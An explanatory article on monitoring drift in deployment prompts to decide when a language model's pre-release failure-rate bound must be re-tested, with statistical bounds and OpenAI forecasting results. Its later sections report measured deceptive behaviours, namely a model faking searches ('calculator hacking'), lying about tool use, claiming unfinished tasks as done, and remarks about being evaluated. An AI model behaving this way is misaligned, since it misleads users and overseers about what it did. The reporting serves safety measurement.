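# Detecting drift in deployment inputs to trigger re-evaluation of failure-rate estimates

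## What a pre-release failure-rate bound says, and why incoming prompts matter

Before releasing a language model, a developer usually tests it on a sample of prompts and uses a fixed rule to grade each response as a failure or not. From the count of failures, the developer can calculate a pre-release bound, which is an upper limit, at a stated level of confidence, on the failure rate (the share of responses that fail). The bound applies to prompts like those in the sample, but after launch people send other prompts, and the mix keeps changing. The developer can detect this drift by comparing incoming prompts with the test prompts, and can test again once they differ so much that the old bound may no longer hold.

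Drift mostly has ordinary causes, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) lists major product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts. The post describes a test that should be less affected by drift than most. OpenAI takes recent real conversations, removes the old model's last response and has the new model write a replacement. Even so, the accompanying paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues' *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, advises reading the resulting rates as conditional on the traffic sampled.

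### The failure rate as an average over prompts

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can produce an acceptable response a thousand times and a bad one the next. Each prompt x therefore has its own failure probability, f(x). Write P for the reference distribution, the distribution of prompts from which the developer drew the test sample, and P(x) for the share of prompt x in it. The failure rate is the average failure probability, weighted by those shares:

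r = Σ P(x) · f(x)

P describes the inputs. The other factor, f, describes how the whole system behaves, meaning the model together with its instructions, tools and filters.

Software engineers have worked with this split for decades. They call the distribution of inputs in actual use an operational profile, and they expect the same program to be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to language models in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*. They estimate a success probability for each domain, such as law or coding, and combine these estimates, weighting each by how much its domain is used.

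The weights matter most when failures are concentrated in a few prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured the failure probability of individual prompts. Many of these probabilities were small but above zero, and much of the risk often came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. In such a case, r depends heavily on how common those few prompts are.

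Let Q be the deployment distribution, the distribution of prompts that users send during the monitoring period. Input drift is any difference between Q and P. A behaviour change is a change in f, which means the system fails more or less often on the same prompt, for instance after a model update. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the inputs change but the response to each input does not. Under that assumption, the new failure rate is Σ Q(x) · f(x), with the old f, so drift affects the failure rate only by changing how often each prompt appears.

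Williams and colleagues created this situation on purpose. They ran GPT-5.4 in the same simulated environment on conversations from its own deployment and on conversations from the deployment of GPT-5.2, an earlier model. Only the conversations differed between the two runs, so any difference in failure rate beyond sampling noise came from them.

Whether the assumption is reasonable outside an experiment depends partly on what x includes. The message "and how much would be too much?" is harmless after a question about salt in bread dough but may not be after a question about sleeping pills. If x includes only the latest message, f(x) can appear to change when only the earlier turns have changed. It is safer to define x as everything the model receives, including the conversation so far.

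### The bound after a clean test

Suppose the developer draws n prompts independently from P and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is r, a single test passes with probability 1 − r, and all n pass with probability (1 − r)^n. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record. The 95% upper limit is the value of r at which a clean record would have had a probability of exactly 5%:

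(1 − r)^n = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small r, the natural logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −2.996, so the limit is close to 3/n. This is known as the rule of three. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, and credited it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Eypasch gives the rule for n above 30, but it is already close at n = 20, where it gives 15% and the exact limit is 14%. At n = 30,000, the rule gives 0.0001 and the exact limit is 0.00009985.

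Other confidence levels only require replacing 0.05 with another number. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, give the general form, 1 − α^(1/n), and solve it for n to plan the size of a trial. A developer can likewise calculate that claiming a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 tests without a failure at 95% confidence, and about 46,000 at 99%.

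When some tests fail, the upper bound can be calculated with the Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact confidence interval for a proportion. One failure in 30,000 tests would put the 95% upper limit at about 0.00016. When no tests fail, the interval's lower limit is zero, as *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so the result is compatible with a system that never fails.

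The 95% describes how the method performs over repeated use, so a developer who applied the rule to many systems would state a bound below the true failure rate at most one time in twenty. The bound is not a best guess at the failure rate, which may be far lower. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, warn that using upper limits out of caution can backfire when they are used in further predictions or decisions.

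### What the bound takes for granted

The derivation needs independent draws from P, which many safety tests do not provide. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports on 9,000 responses per model, all to the same 90 prompts. This is a good way to learn f(x) for those 90 prompts, but using n = 9,000 in the rule of three would be a mistake because the responses carry no information about any other prompt.

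Test prompts that researchers choose for their difficulty also represent a different population from the prompts users send. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) tested Ash, a mental-health chatbot, on published sets of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and found failure rates between 0.4% and 11.27%. In 20,000 real conversations, they found three mentions of self-harm risk (0.015%) that did not trigger a crisis intervention. The difference in prompts does not explain the whole gap, because the test runs left out the safety classifier used in the live product and the two settings counted failures differently. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes Ash. Still, failure rates from test sets like these and failure rates in use cannot substitute for each other.

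*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) shows how badly a guarantee can fail when the inputs change. The experimenters used ordinary prompts to calibrate a threshold for deciding which questions a model would answer, aiming to keep the risk of error within 10%. At that threshold, the risk was 7.8% on prompts in formal academic phrasing but 20.3%, about twice the limit, on prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning.

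Grading has to be accurate too. If the grader catches only half of all failures, 30,000 clean grades support a bound of 1 in 5,000, because they limit only the rate of failures the grader can detect. The definition of failure also has to stay the same. In the experiments on 90 prompts, 6.1% of the responses from GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model, were gibberish, while Google's Gemma produced almost none. Counting gibberish as failure would add up to 6.1 percentage points to GPT-OSS's failure rate and almost nothing to Gemma's.

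The bound also assumes that the system behaves after launch as it did in the test. The largest forecasting error that Williams and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns and later measured 35.2. They attributed most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so monitoring prompts would not have revealed it.

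*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "transport assumption" for the assumption that test results carry over to use, and stresses that the test itself does not check it. The paper studies agents that attempt dangerous tasks in several stages, where a "clean sheet" means that the agent never got through a stage. It calculates that ten failed attempts at each of four stages support a claim of at most 1% risk over 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but over only 10 attempts if the agent keeps its progress.

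### A running example

If a developer tests a model on 30,000 prompts drawn from P and finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate on prompts from P is 1 in 10,000. A large developer can test at this scale. OpenAI expects its simulations to be able to measure behaviours as rare as about 1 in 200,000 messages.

The traffic has three groups: everyday writing (A), coding (B), and questions about medication and self-harm (C). The table gives each group's true failure rate, which the tester does not know, and its share of traffic at release and after two possible changes. The example assumes a simple form of covariate shift, with a constant failure rate within each group.

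| Group | True failure rate | Share at release | After change 1 | After change 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday writing | 0.00001 | 70% | 69% | 40% |
| B: coding | 0.00002 | 29% | 29% | 59% |
| C: medication and self-harm | 0.005 | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **0.0000628** | **0.000113** | **0.000066** |

At release, the true failure rate is somewhat below the bound. The clean record was a little lucky, because a system with this failure rate passes all 30,000 tests only about 15% of the time.

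Group C makes up 1% of the prompts and produces about 80% of the failures. A failure rate of 0.005 (0.5%) in this group is plausible. Anthropic reports that three Claude models of the 4.5 generation, since superseded, responded appropriately to 98.6% to 99.3% of synthetic requests involving clear risk of suicide or self-harm, a failure rate of 0.7% to 1.4%. Group C also contains routine questions about medicines, so its rate could plausibly be lower.

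Change 1 moves one percentage point of traffic from everyday writing to group C. The failure rate rises by about 80%, to 0.000113, which is above the bound. Change 2 moves thirty points from everyday writing to coding, and the failure rate barely changes. It is 0.000066, still below the bound. If the developer's tolerance equals the bound, change 1 is harmful drift and change 2 is benign drift, even though change 2 moves far more traffic.

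The tester cannot determine this from the test results. About 300 of the 30,000 prompts came from group C, and by the rule of three, seeing no failures in 300 prompts bounds that group's failure rate at 1%, a hundred times the overall bound. Using inequalities that convert a bound under P into a bound under Q, the tester can calculate how much drift is tolerable without knowing the true rates, but only by assuming something close to the worst case.

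### Why monitor prompts at all

Failures are rare and take a lot of work to confirm, which makes it hard to monitor them directly instead of monitoring prompts. To find the three missed cases in the Ash conversations, Stamatis and colleagues ran a grading model four times over every conversation. Two clinical psychologists then read the conversations that the grading model had flagged but the product's own classifier had not, and a third settled disagreements. The true number of missed cases could be higher than three, because nobody read the conversations that the grading model did not flag.

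Prompts, by contrast, arrive by the thousand, and a small model can sort them by topic cheaply. In 10,000 prompts, the developer in the example expects about 100 from group C at release and about 200 after change 1. The first count varies by about 10 by chance, so the doubling is easy to detect. The expected number of failures in the same 10,000 responses rises from 0.6 to 1.1, a change too small to detect.

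However, a prompt monitor has no access to f. If it reacts only to the size of a change, it will flag the harmless move from writing to coding and may miss the doubling of group C. Much of the work is choosing measures that respond to changes that affect the failure rate.

Any monitor makes two kinds of error. A false alarm is an alarm when nothing has changed, and each one costs the developer an unnecessary investigation, perhaps a full re-test. Detection delay is the number of prompts that go by between a real change and the alarm, and during that time users are exposed to a failure rate that the developer no longer has grounds to claim. A more sensitive monitor shortens the delay and raises more false alarms. (An alarm at change 2 is not false in this sense, since the traffic did change, but it too may lead to a re-test that the failure rate did not call for.)

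The developer first fixes the definition of failure, tests the model on a sample from P, states the bound, and works out how much drift the bound can tolerate. The developer then chooses a measure of the difference between Q and P, a test that applies it continuously to incoming prompts, and an alarm threshold that balances false alarms against delay in detection. The developer also grades a small sample of live responses, because monitoring prompts cannot reveal a change in the model's behaviour. When an alarm fires, the developer finds out what changed and, if the change could matter, retests the model on current prompts and replaces the bound.

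## Working out how much drift the bound can absorb

How much drift a bound can absorb depends on the highest failure rate the developer will accept. Call that rate T and the pre-release bound U, which is 0.0001 in the running example. The gap between them is the headroom. If T is also 0.0001, there is no headroom, and any drift towards riskier prompts may push the failure rate above T. If T is 0.0002, the failure rate can start as high as U, double, and still be acceptable.

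After choosing T, the developer asks which changes in the mix of prompts could push the failure rate above T, assuming that the system behaves as it did in the test. The failure rates under P and Q are written r_P and r_Q. The developer does not know f(x) for individual prompts, but knows that it lies between 0 and 1 and, with 95% confidence, that r_P is at most U. Several inequalities combine these two facts with a measure of the distance between P and Q to give an upper limit on r_Q.

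### Total variation

The total variation distance, TV, is half the sum of |Q(x) − P(x)| over all prompts. Some prompts gain share and others lose it, and the gains equal the losses, so TV is also the total share gained. The change in the failure rate is

r_Q − r_P = Σ (Q(x) − P(x)) · f(x)

Leaving out the prompts that lost share can only make the right-hand side larger, and so can replacing f(x) by 1 for the rest. What remains is TV, so

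r_Q ≤ r_P + TV

This limit covers the worst case, in which every prompt that gained share fails every time. With a TV of 0.05, the failure rate could therefore be as high as 0.0501, about 500 times the bound. To rule out a failure rate more than double the bound, the developer would have to show that TV is no more than 0.0001.

That would be hard to show. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, use the same inequality to bound how often a detector flags human writing as AI-written when the human writing changes. They point out that a small deployment sample cannot by itself give an upper bound on TV if the documents can vary without restriction. Prompts have the same problem because most long prompts occur only once, so two samples from the same distribution can share almost none.

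### Chi-square divergence

The likelihood ratio w(x) = Q(x)/P(x) is how many times as common prompt x is in current inputs, Q, as in the test distribution, P. The chi-square divergence, χ², is the average of (w(x) − 1)² under P, so prompts that have become many times more common count heavily.

Because w(x) − 1 averages to zero under P, subtracting the constant r_P from f(x) makes no difference to the change in the failure rate:

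r_Q − r_P = Σ P(x) · (w(x) − 1) · (f(x) − r_P)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √χ² times the standard deviation of f under P. For a quantity between 0 and 1 with average r_P, the standard deviation is at most √(r_P(1 − r_P)), so

r_Q ≤ r_P + √(χ² · r_P(1 − r_P))

With χ² = 0.1 and r_P = 0.0001, the limit is 0.0033, or 33 times the bound. To rule out a doubling, χ² must be about 0.0001 or less.

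The square root weakens the bound for rare failures, because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself. Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, study how the probability of a rare event responds to changes in a model's parameters. They call a closely related bound "rather useless" because the ratio of the bound to the event's probability grows as one over the square root of that probability. A developer who ran 100 times as many tests, and so lowered U to 0.000001, would lower the limit at χ² = 0.1 only about tenfold, to 0.00032.

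The bound cannot be tightened without more information, because some drift reaches it. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 always fails and the others never do. If the failing prompts become 32.6 times as common, and the others all become rarer by the same small factor, χ² is 0.1 and the failure rate rises to 0.0033.

### The maximum likelihood ratio

Let W be the largest value of w(x). Then

r_Q = Σ P(x) · w(x) · f(x) ≤ W · Σ P(x) · f(x) = W · r_P

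If no prompt is more than twice as common as it was in the test distribution, the failure rate cannot have more than doubled. This limit shrinks in proportion to the failure rate, which makes it the most useful of the three for rare failures. Its weakness is that a single kind of prompt can determine W, and if Q contains prompts that never occur under P, W is infinite. (So is χ². TV stays finite but allows for every new prompt to fail.)

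The chi-square and maximum-ratio limits belong to one family, based on the Rényi divergence. In *Multiple Source Adaptation and the Rényi Divergence* (2012), Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh prove, for any order α above 1, an inequality that in the notation used here is

r_Q ≤ (Σ P(x) · w(x)^α)^(1/α) · r_P^((α−1)/α)

The proof applies Hölder's inequality (a generalisation of Cauchy–Schwarz) once, then uses the fact that raising f(x) to a power above 1 cannot increase it. The Rényi divergence of order α is the logarithm of the sum, divided by α − 1. At order 2 the sum is 1 + χ², and as α tends to infinity the inequality becomes r_Q ≤ W · r_P.

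Higher orders give tighter bounds for rare failures. For change 1 in the running example, in which the share of group C (medication and self-harm) doubles from 1% to 2%, the inequality gives 0.010 at order 2, 0.00032 at order 10 and 0.0002 as the order goes to infinity. The order-2 figure is looser than the chi-square limit above because its proof doesn't subtract the average. Even with no drift, the order-2 inequality would give √0.0001, or 0.01.

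Mansour and colleagues also show that their inequality is almost tight, using an example in which all the added traffic falls on inputs that fail.

Engineers who test safety systems derived the maximum-ratio limit in a different way. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, consider systems that shut down a nuclear reactor when something goes wrong. At Britain's Sizewell B power station, such a system was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000. The test has to include each class of emergency in proportion to how often it will occur, and nobody knows those proportions exactly.

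Suppose the developer runs n_g tests in each group g, whose failure rate is r_g, and sees no failures. The probability of this result is at most exp(−Σ n_g · r_g). Failure rates that would make the probability lower than 5% are ruled out at 95% confidence, so Σ n_g · r_g is at most ln 20, or about 3. With new shares Q_g, the overall failure rate is Σ Q_g · r_g, which is largest when all the failures fall in the group with the highest ratio of share to tests, Q_g/n_g. The overall failure rate is therefore at most about 3 times that ratio. If the tests followed the old shares, this bound is W times the old one.

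Bishop and Povyakalo explain the result as a loss of relevant tests. After change 1, group C should make up 2% of a representative sample. The 300 tests from group C are enough for a sample of only 15,000, so half of the 30,000 tests no longer count and the bound doubles.

### Group-wise limits

None of these measures depends on which prompts are dangerous. The developer can use that knowledge by finding an upper limit U_g on the failure rate of each group and weighting it by the group's new share:

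r_Q ≤ Σ Q_g · U_g

The inequality holds if no change in the mix of prompts within a group has raised that group's failure rate above U_g.

Setting a separate limit for each group gives a looser overall limit, because each one rests only on that group's tests. The 21,000 clean tests in group A (everyday writing) support a limit of about 0.00014 on its failure rate, the 8,700 in group B (coding) about 0.00034, and the 300 in group C only about 0.01. Weighted by the original shares, each group contributes 0.0001, so the group-wise limit is 0.0003 before any drift, three times the bound from the same tests. With twenty groups, it would be twenty times the bound. If each limit holds with 95% confidence, the chance that all three hold could be as low as 85%. To have 95% confidence in all three, the developer would have to state each at about 98.3% confidence, which raises the total to 0.0004.

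One way to reduce this penalty is to use evidence from the other groups when estimating failure rates for groups with few tests, as in the hierarchical method of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents that read official hazard statements for chemicals. None of three agents failed on substances with a single statement, but their upper limits on the failure rate for this group differed, largely because the agents had failed at different rates on the other group. Sharing evidence is reasonable when groups have similar failure rates. In the running example, group C fails 500 times as often as group A, so sharing evidence could make group C look much safer than it is.

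The shares are estimates too, but they are usually the smaller problem. When Tunctürk and colleagues let the share of single-statement substances vary between 5% and 35% instead of fixing it at 20%, the width of the range of possible failure rates for a system of three voting agents grew from 0.026 to 0.038. Most of that width came from uncertainty about the agents. A chatbot developer can estimate shares even more easily, since a share of 2% in a sample of 10,000 prompts has a standard error of only 0.14 percentage points.

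### The two changes compared

The table shows each measure for change 1 and for change 2, the thirty-point move from everyday writing to coding. The calculations assume that the mix within each group stays the same. If that mix also changed, the distances between the full distributions would be larger, because grouping prompts can hide drift but not create it.

| Measure | Change 1: value | Change 1: limit on failure rate | Change 2: value | Change 2: limit on failure rate |
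|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.01 | 0.0101 | 0.30 | 0.3001 |
| Chi-square divergence | 0.010 | 0.0011 | 0.44 | 0.0067 |
| Maximum likelihood ratio | 2.0 | 0.00020 | 2.03 | 0.00020 |
| Group-wise, limits from the 30,000 clean tests | – | 0.00040 | – | 0.00036 |
| Group-wise, true group rates | – | 0.000113 | – | 0.000066 |

Total variation and chi-square are far larger for change 2, although that change barely affects the failure rate. The maximum likelihood ratio is the same for both changes because each doubles one group's share, regardless of whether that group is coding or self-harm.

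A group-wise calculation can separate the two changes, but only with good estimates for each group. The limits in the fourth row come from the release test alone and mainly reflect how many tests each group received. They would be the same if group C were perfectly safe. Only the true rates, in the last row, separate the two changes.

### New kinds of prompt

After launch, people may start using a system for something that was not in the test sample. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) states that when the old data do not cover the new inputs, the error rate on them cannot be estimated reliably without further assumptions, however much old data there is.

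The cautious approach is to treat an unseen kind of prompt as untested and set the upper limit on its failure rate to 1. If it makes up 0.5% of traffic, it could add 0.005 to the overall failure rate, which is fifty times the bound of 0.0001. The maximum likelihood ratio gives nearly the same answer. If a kind of prompt did not appear in 30,000 test prompts, we can be 95% confident that its share was no more than 0.0001. If its share is now 0.005, it has become at least fifty times as common, and multiplying the bound by fifty also gives 0.005.

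This limit is alarming, but a small test can reduce it. By the method of Bishop and Povyakalo, the new kind needs as many tests as it would have had in a representative sample, which is 150 (0.5% of 30,000). If the developer draws 150 prompts of the new kind from live traffic and none of the responses fails, the bound of 0.0001 holds for the new mix, provided that the other groups have shrunk in proportion. A small group of unseen prompts is therefore a good reason to run a small test quickly rather than repeat the whole release test.

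Whether a prompt counts as new depends on how the developer groups prompts. Requests to summarise medical records might form a new group or belong with everyday writing. If the developer treats them as everyday writing, that group's low failure-rate bound will apply to them, even though no test of such requests supports it.

### Adjusting test results for known drift

Because r_Q = Σ P(x) · w(x) · f(x), a developer could reuse the old test results, counting each one w(x) times. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes this for tests of AI systems, class by class, when the available test cases do not follow the distribution expected in use. But if the test found no failures, the weighted failure rate is zero whatever the weights, so the developer still needs an upper limit on r_Q.

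Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) calculate such limits for language models in *Prompt Risk Control*, using graded prompts from the old distribution and ungraded prompts from the new one. They train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and use its output to estimate w(x), with a margin of error. They then keep each graded prompt with probability w(x)/b, where b is at least as large as any estimate of w(x). The remaining prompts approximately follow the new distribution, so a standard bound applies to them after a correction for errors in the estimates.

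If the ratios are exact and b = W, about n/W of the n prompts remain. For change 1, this procedure would keep all 300 prompts from group C and about half of the rest, for a total of 15,000, which matches the count of relevant tests.

Zollo and colleagues tried the method on an older model, Flan-T5-XXL, using 40,000 scored examples from a set of ordinary user queries and about 39,000 unscored prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. They calculated an upper limit on the median toxicity score. Without an adjustment for drift, the limit from the ordinary queries was 0.00078, slightly below the actual value of 0.00083 on the hostile prompts, so it failed. The adjusted limit of 0.01541 held but was almost nineteen times the actual value.

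Other guarantees of this type also require w(x) to have a maximum. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves one for bounded ratios and excludes unbounded ones. It notes that capping the largest weights makes an estimate more stable but generally biases it. In monitoring, the largest weights belong to the prompts whose frequency has grown most, so capping them may hide the drift that the developer needs to detect.

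Drift weakens an estimate less when errors are common enough to measure. *Conformalized Quantile Regression and Minimax Limits of Fixed-Score Calibration* (2026) studies how accurately m examples from the old distribution can calibrate prediction intervals for the new one when the ratios are known. In the hardest cases, the error is proportional to √((1 + χ²)/m), as if only m/(1 + χ²) examples counted. On that basis, 30,000 examples would be worth about 29,700 after change 1 and about 21,000 after change 2. This helps little after a clean test, because there are no failures to reweight and the worst case is still that all the undetected failures lie in the group that grew most.

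### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

Many people will object that these limits are far too high because they assume the worst case, in which all the new traffic falls on the prompts where the model is most likely to fail. There is no reason to expect ordinary drift to follow that pattern. If more students ask for help with essays in September, for example, the increase is mostly unrelated to the rare prompts on which the model fails.

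Experiments by Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, partly support the objection. Their upper limit on the error rate uses the Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions differ. They generated 100,000 random changes in the class shares of two datasets, one of images and one of Yelp reviews. The limit always held, but it was clearly above the actual error rates. They note that the random changes may have missed the worst case.

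In another experiment, they trained a classifier on handwritten digits whose colour indicated the correct label, then mixed in digits with the colours reversed. The drift affected exactly the inputs that the classifier got wrong, and the bound was quite tight.

Drift in prompts can take either form. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, spread because the model fails on them, so their share of traffic grows. Measurements of past drift can show what is typical, but they cannot rule out drift toward prompts the model fails on.

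The developer can justify less caution only by assuming something about where drift can fall. Gui, Barber and Ma (2024), in *Distributionally robust risk evaluation with an isotonic constraint*, assume that the true likelihood ratio rises whenever an estimated one does. The estimates can then be wrong in size as long as they rank the inputs correctly, and drift cannot make failing inputs more common relative to other inputs with the same estimated ratio.

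They tested the idea by calibrating prediction intervals on white wines and applying them to red wines, aiming to contain the true quality score 90% of the time. Unadjusted intervals contained it less than 90% of the time, as did intervals adjusted with estimated ratios alone. Worst-case intervals contained it more than 90% of the time but were extremely wide. Adding the ranking assumption brought coverage to 90% without making the intervals excessively wide.

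A similar assumption for prompts is that drift changes each group's share but not the mix of prompts within it. The chi-square inequality then requires only the standard deviation of failure rates between groups, instead of between individual prompts. With the true rates in the running example, that standard deviation is 0.0005, compared with a worst case of 0.0079. This lowers the limit for change 1 from 0.00086 to 0.000113, the actual failure rate after the change.

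The assumption is powerful. The developer can check part of it by splitting group C into subgroups, such as dosage questions and mentions of self-harm, and seeing whether their proportions have changed. It would be a bad assumption during a wave of jailbreaks.

### Setting the tolerance

Under this assumption, the developer can turn the headroom into an alarm rule. The failure rate rises by at most the sum, over the groups that have grown, of the increase in share times the group's upper limit. The drift is tolerable as long as

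Σ (Q_g − P_g) · U_g ≤ T − U, summed over the groups that have grown

This is the total variation inequality with each group's own limit in place of 1, except that untested groups keep the value 1. Each group's tolerance therefore depends on its failure rate, whereas the usual thresholds for the population stability index are the same for every group.

Suppose T is 0.00015, which leaves headroom of 0.00005. The developer tests 10,000 more prompts from group C, finds 50 failures, and gets an upper limit of about 0.0063 on the group's failure rate. The developer also runs more coding tests, reaching 30,000 without a failure, which gives a limit of 0.0001. Group C's share can then grow by 0.8 percentage points before the alarm fires, and coding's share can grow by 50 points. The one-point rise in change 1 therefore sets off the alarm, but the thirty-point rise in change 2 does not. Distinguishing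 the two changes takes about 31,000 extra tests, slightly more than the original release test.

An alarm under this rule means that the tests no longer support the claim, though the failure rate may not have passed T. After change 1, for example, the rate is 0.000113, still below 0.00015, but the developer can't know this without further tests.

It often takes less effort to build in a margin for drift before release, particularly for rare groups. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 clean tests, a bound of 0.001, and one class that has six of the tests (0.2%). If that class grows by ten percentage points, the bound rises to 0.040. With 300 extra tests in that class, a ten-point rise in any one class multiplies the bound by at most about 2.3. With 300 extra tests in each of the five classes, such a rise does not raise the bound.

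The alternative is to run extra tests as the traffic changes. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) describes a system that recalculates its upper bound on risk, class by class, whenever the monitored mix of inputs changes. Keeping the bound constant may require an unlimited number of tests, so the paper also describes a strategy that fixes the number of tests and another that combines both approaches.

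If the developer can say only how large each group might become, then by the same mathematics the number of clean tests each group needs is 3 times its largest plausible share, divided by T. For a T of 0.0001, a group that might make up all of the traffic needs 30,000 tests, and one that will never exceed 5% needs 1,500. In the running example, 1,500 tests of group C would almost certainly find failures, since a system that fails on 0.5% of these prompts has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing them all. The developer would then learn before launch that the system cannot tolerate group C growing to 5% of traffic, because that group alone would produce a failure rate of 0.00025, which is above T.

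## How far real traffic has drifted and how failure rates moved

Under worst-case assumptions, a small drift can multiply a rare failure rate by a hundred. Measuring the actual effect requires running one model on prompts from private conversations in two periods and grading both sets of responses by the same rule, so few people outside the large developers can do it. The most direct evidence comes from OpenAI, which has compared the same model's failure rates on ChatGPT traffic from two periods. A Dartmouth College study covers many more kinds of drift, but it measures how well small models answer rather than safety failures.

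### Replaying old conversations through a new model

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) from August 2025 to March 2026. In their method, Deployment Simulation, a new model answers a randomly chosen user message from a past conversation, given everything that came before it.

A grading model then checks the response for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are harmful content or harmful handling of sensitive conversations, such as hate, sexual content and unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing the output of a tool or claiming to have finished a task. After release, the researchers run the same graders on the new model's live conversations, so the forecast and the outcome are measured the same way.

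The team registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and revised them in April, after the release, because it had made the simulation more realistic. Nobody on it looked at the outcomes until the day after the revision. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

The researchers measure error by dividing the larger of the forecast and true rates by the smaller, so a perfect forecast has an error of 1. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

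The sample includes only conversations from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excludes temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from employees, enterprise customers, the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The results therefore describe consumer chat, and a developer of coding agents would need separate measurements.

### Separating changed inputs from an unrealistic environment

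A forecast can miss because people send different prompts after the release, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of the live product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues compared three failure rates for GPT-5.4 in each category:

- the simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, which was the forecast
- the simulated rate on conversations from GPT-5.4's own deployment
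- the live rate, measured on the responses that GPT-5.4 gave to users

A gap between the two simulated rates reflects the change in inputs. The live rate and the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations use the same inputs, so a gap between them reflects a difference in environment, such as a search tool that works differently in the simulation.

Suppose the live rate is 30 per 100,000, and the simulated rates are 20 on the new conversations and 25 on the old ones. The environment error is 30/20, or 1.5, and the input error is 25/20, or 1.25. The forecast is off by only 30/25, or 1.2, because the two errors partly cancel. An accurate forecast is therefore weak evidence that the inputs stayed the same.

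In the real data, the change in inputs alone moved failure rates by a factor of at most about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulated responses were generated with different software from the live product. They have since corrected this.

Some of the difference behind the 2.5 figure may come from how the older model wrote, because the old conversations contain GPT-5.2's earlier responses as well as the users' messages. The inputs can therefore change even if users behave the same way.

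Chance may also have inflated the figure. It is the largest of 20 errors, none of which can be below 1, and some of the failures are very rare. If a failure has a true rate of 5 per 100,000, a sample of 200,000 responses will contain about ten cases. Even without drift, the rates from two such samples will differ by a factor of more than 2.4 about one time in twenty.

However, it covers a single pair of releases, and the midpoints of the two sampling periods are only about ten weeks apart. A longer gap could produce a larger change.

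OpenAI's later publications update only the environment side of this comparison. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a median environment error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, measured by replaying GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, but it gives no matching figure for inputs. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much.

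OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor on a matched set of tasks. Matching the tasks is a good way to compare models, but it removes the effect of input drift. OpenAI cautions that the result does not directly measure safety outside the company, where the inputs are different.

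### Changes between releases and from week to week

The live rates show how much failure rates moved when everything could change, including the model, the users and the product. The table gives six of the nine categories for which the researchers published rates for all four models.

| Failures per 100,000 responses | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
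| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |

Across the nine categories and three model changes, rates changed by a median factor of about 1.5. Only two of the 27 changes exceeded a factor of 4, both in extremism, where the starting rates were so low that a few cases could change them a lot. The self-harm rate hardly changed, and it is close to the 5 per 100,000 that group C (medication and self-harm) contributes in the running example.

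Some deceptive behaviours changed more. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, lying about tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, while the model's remarks that it was being evaluated fell from 10.3 to 2.2.

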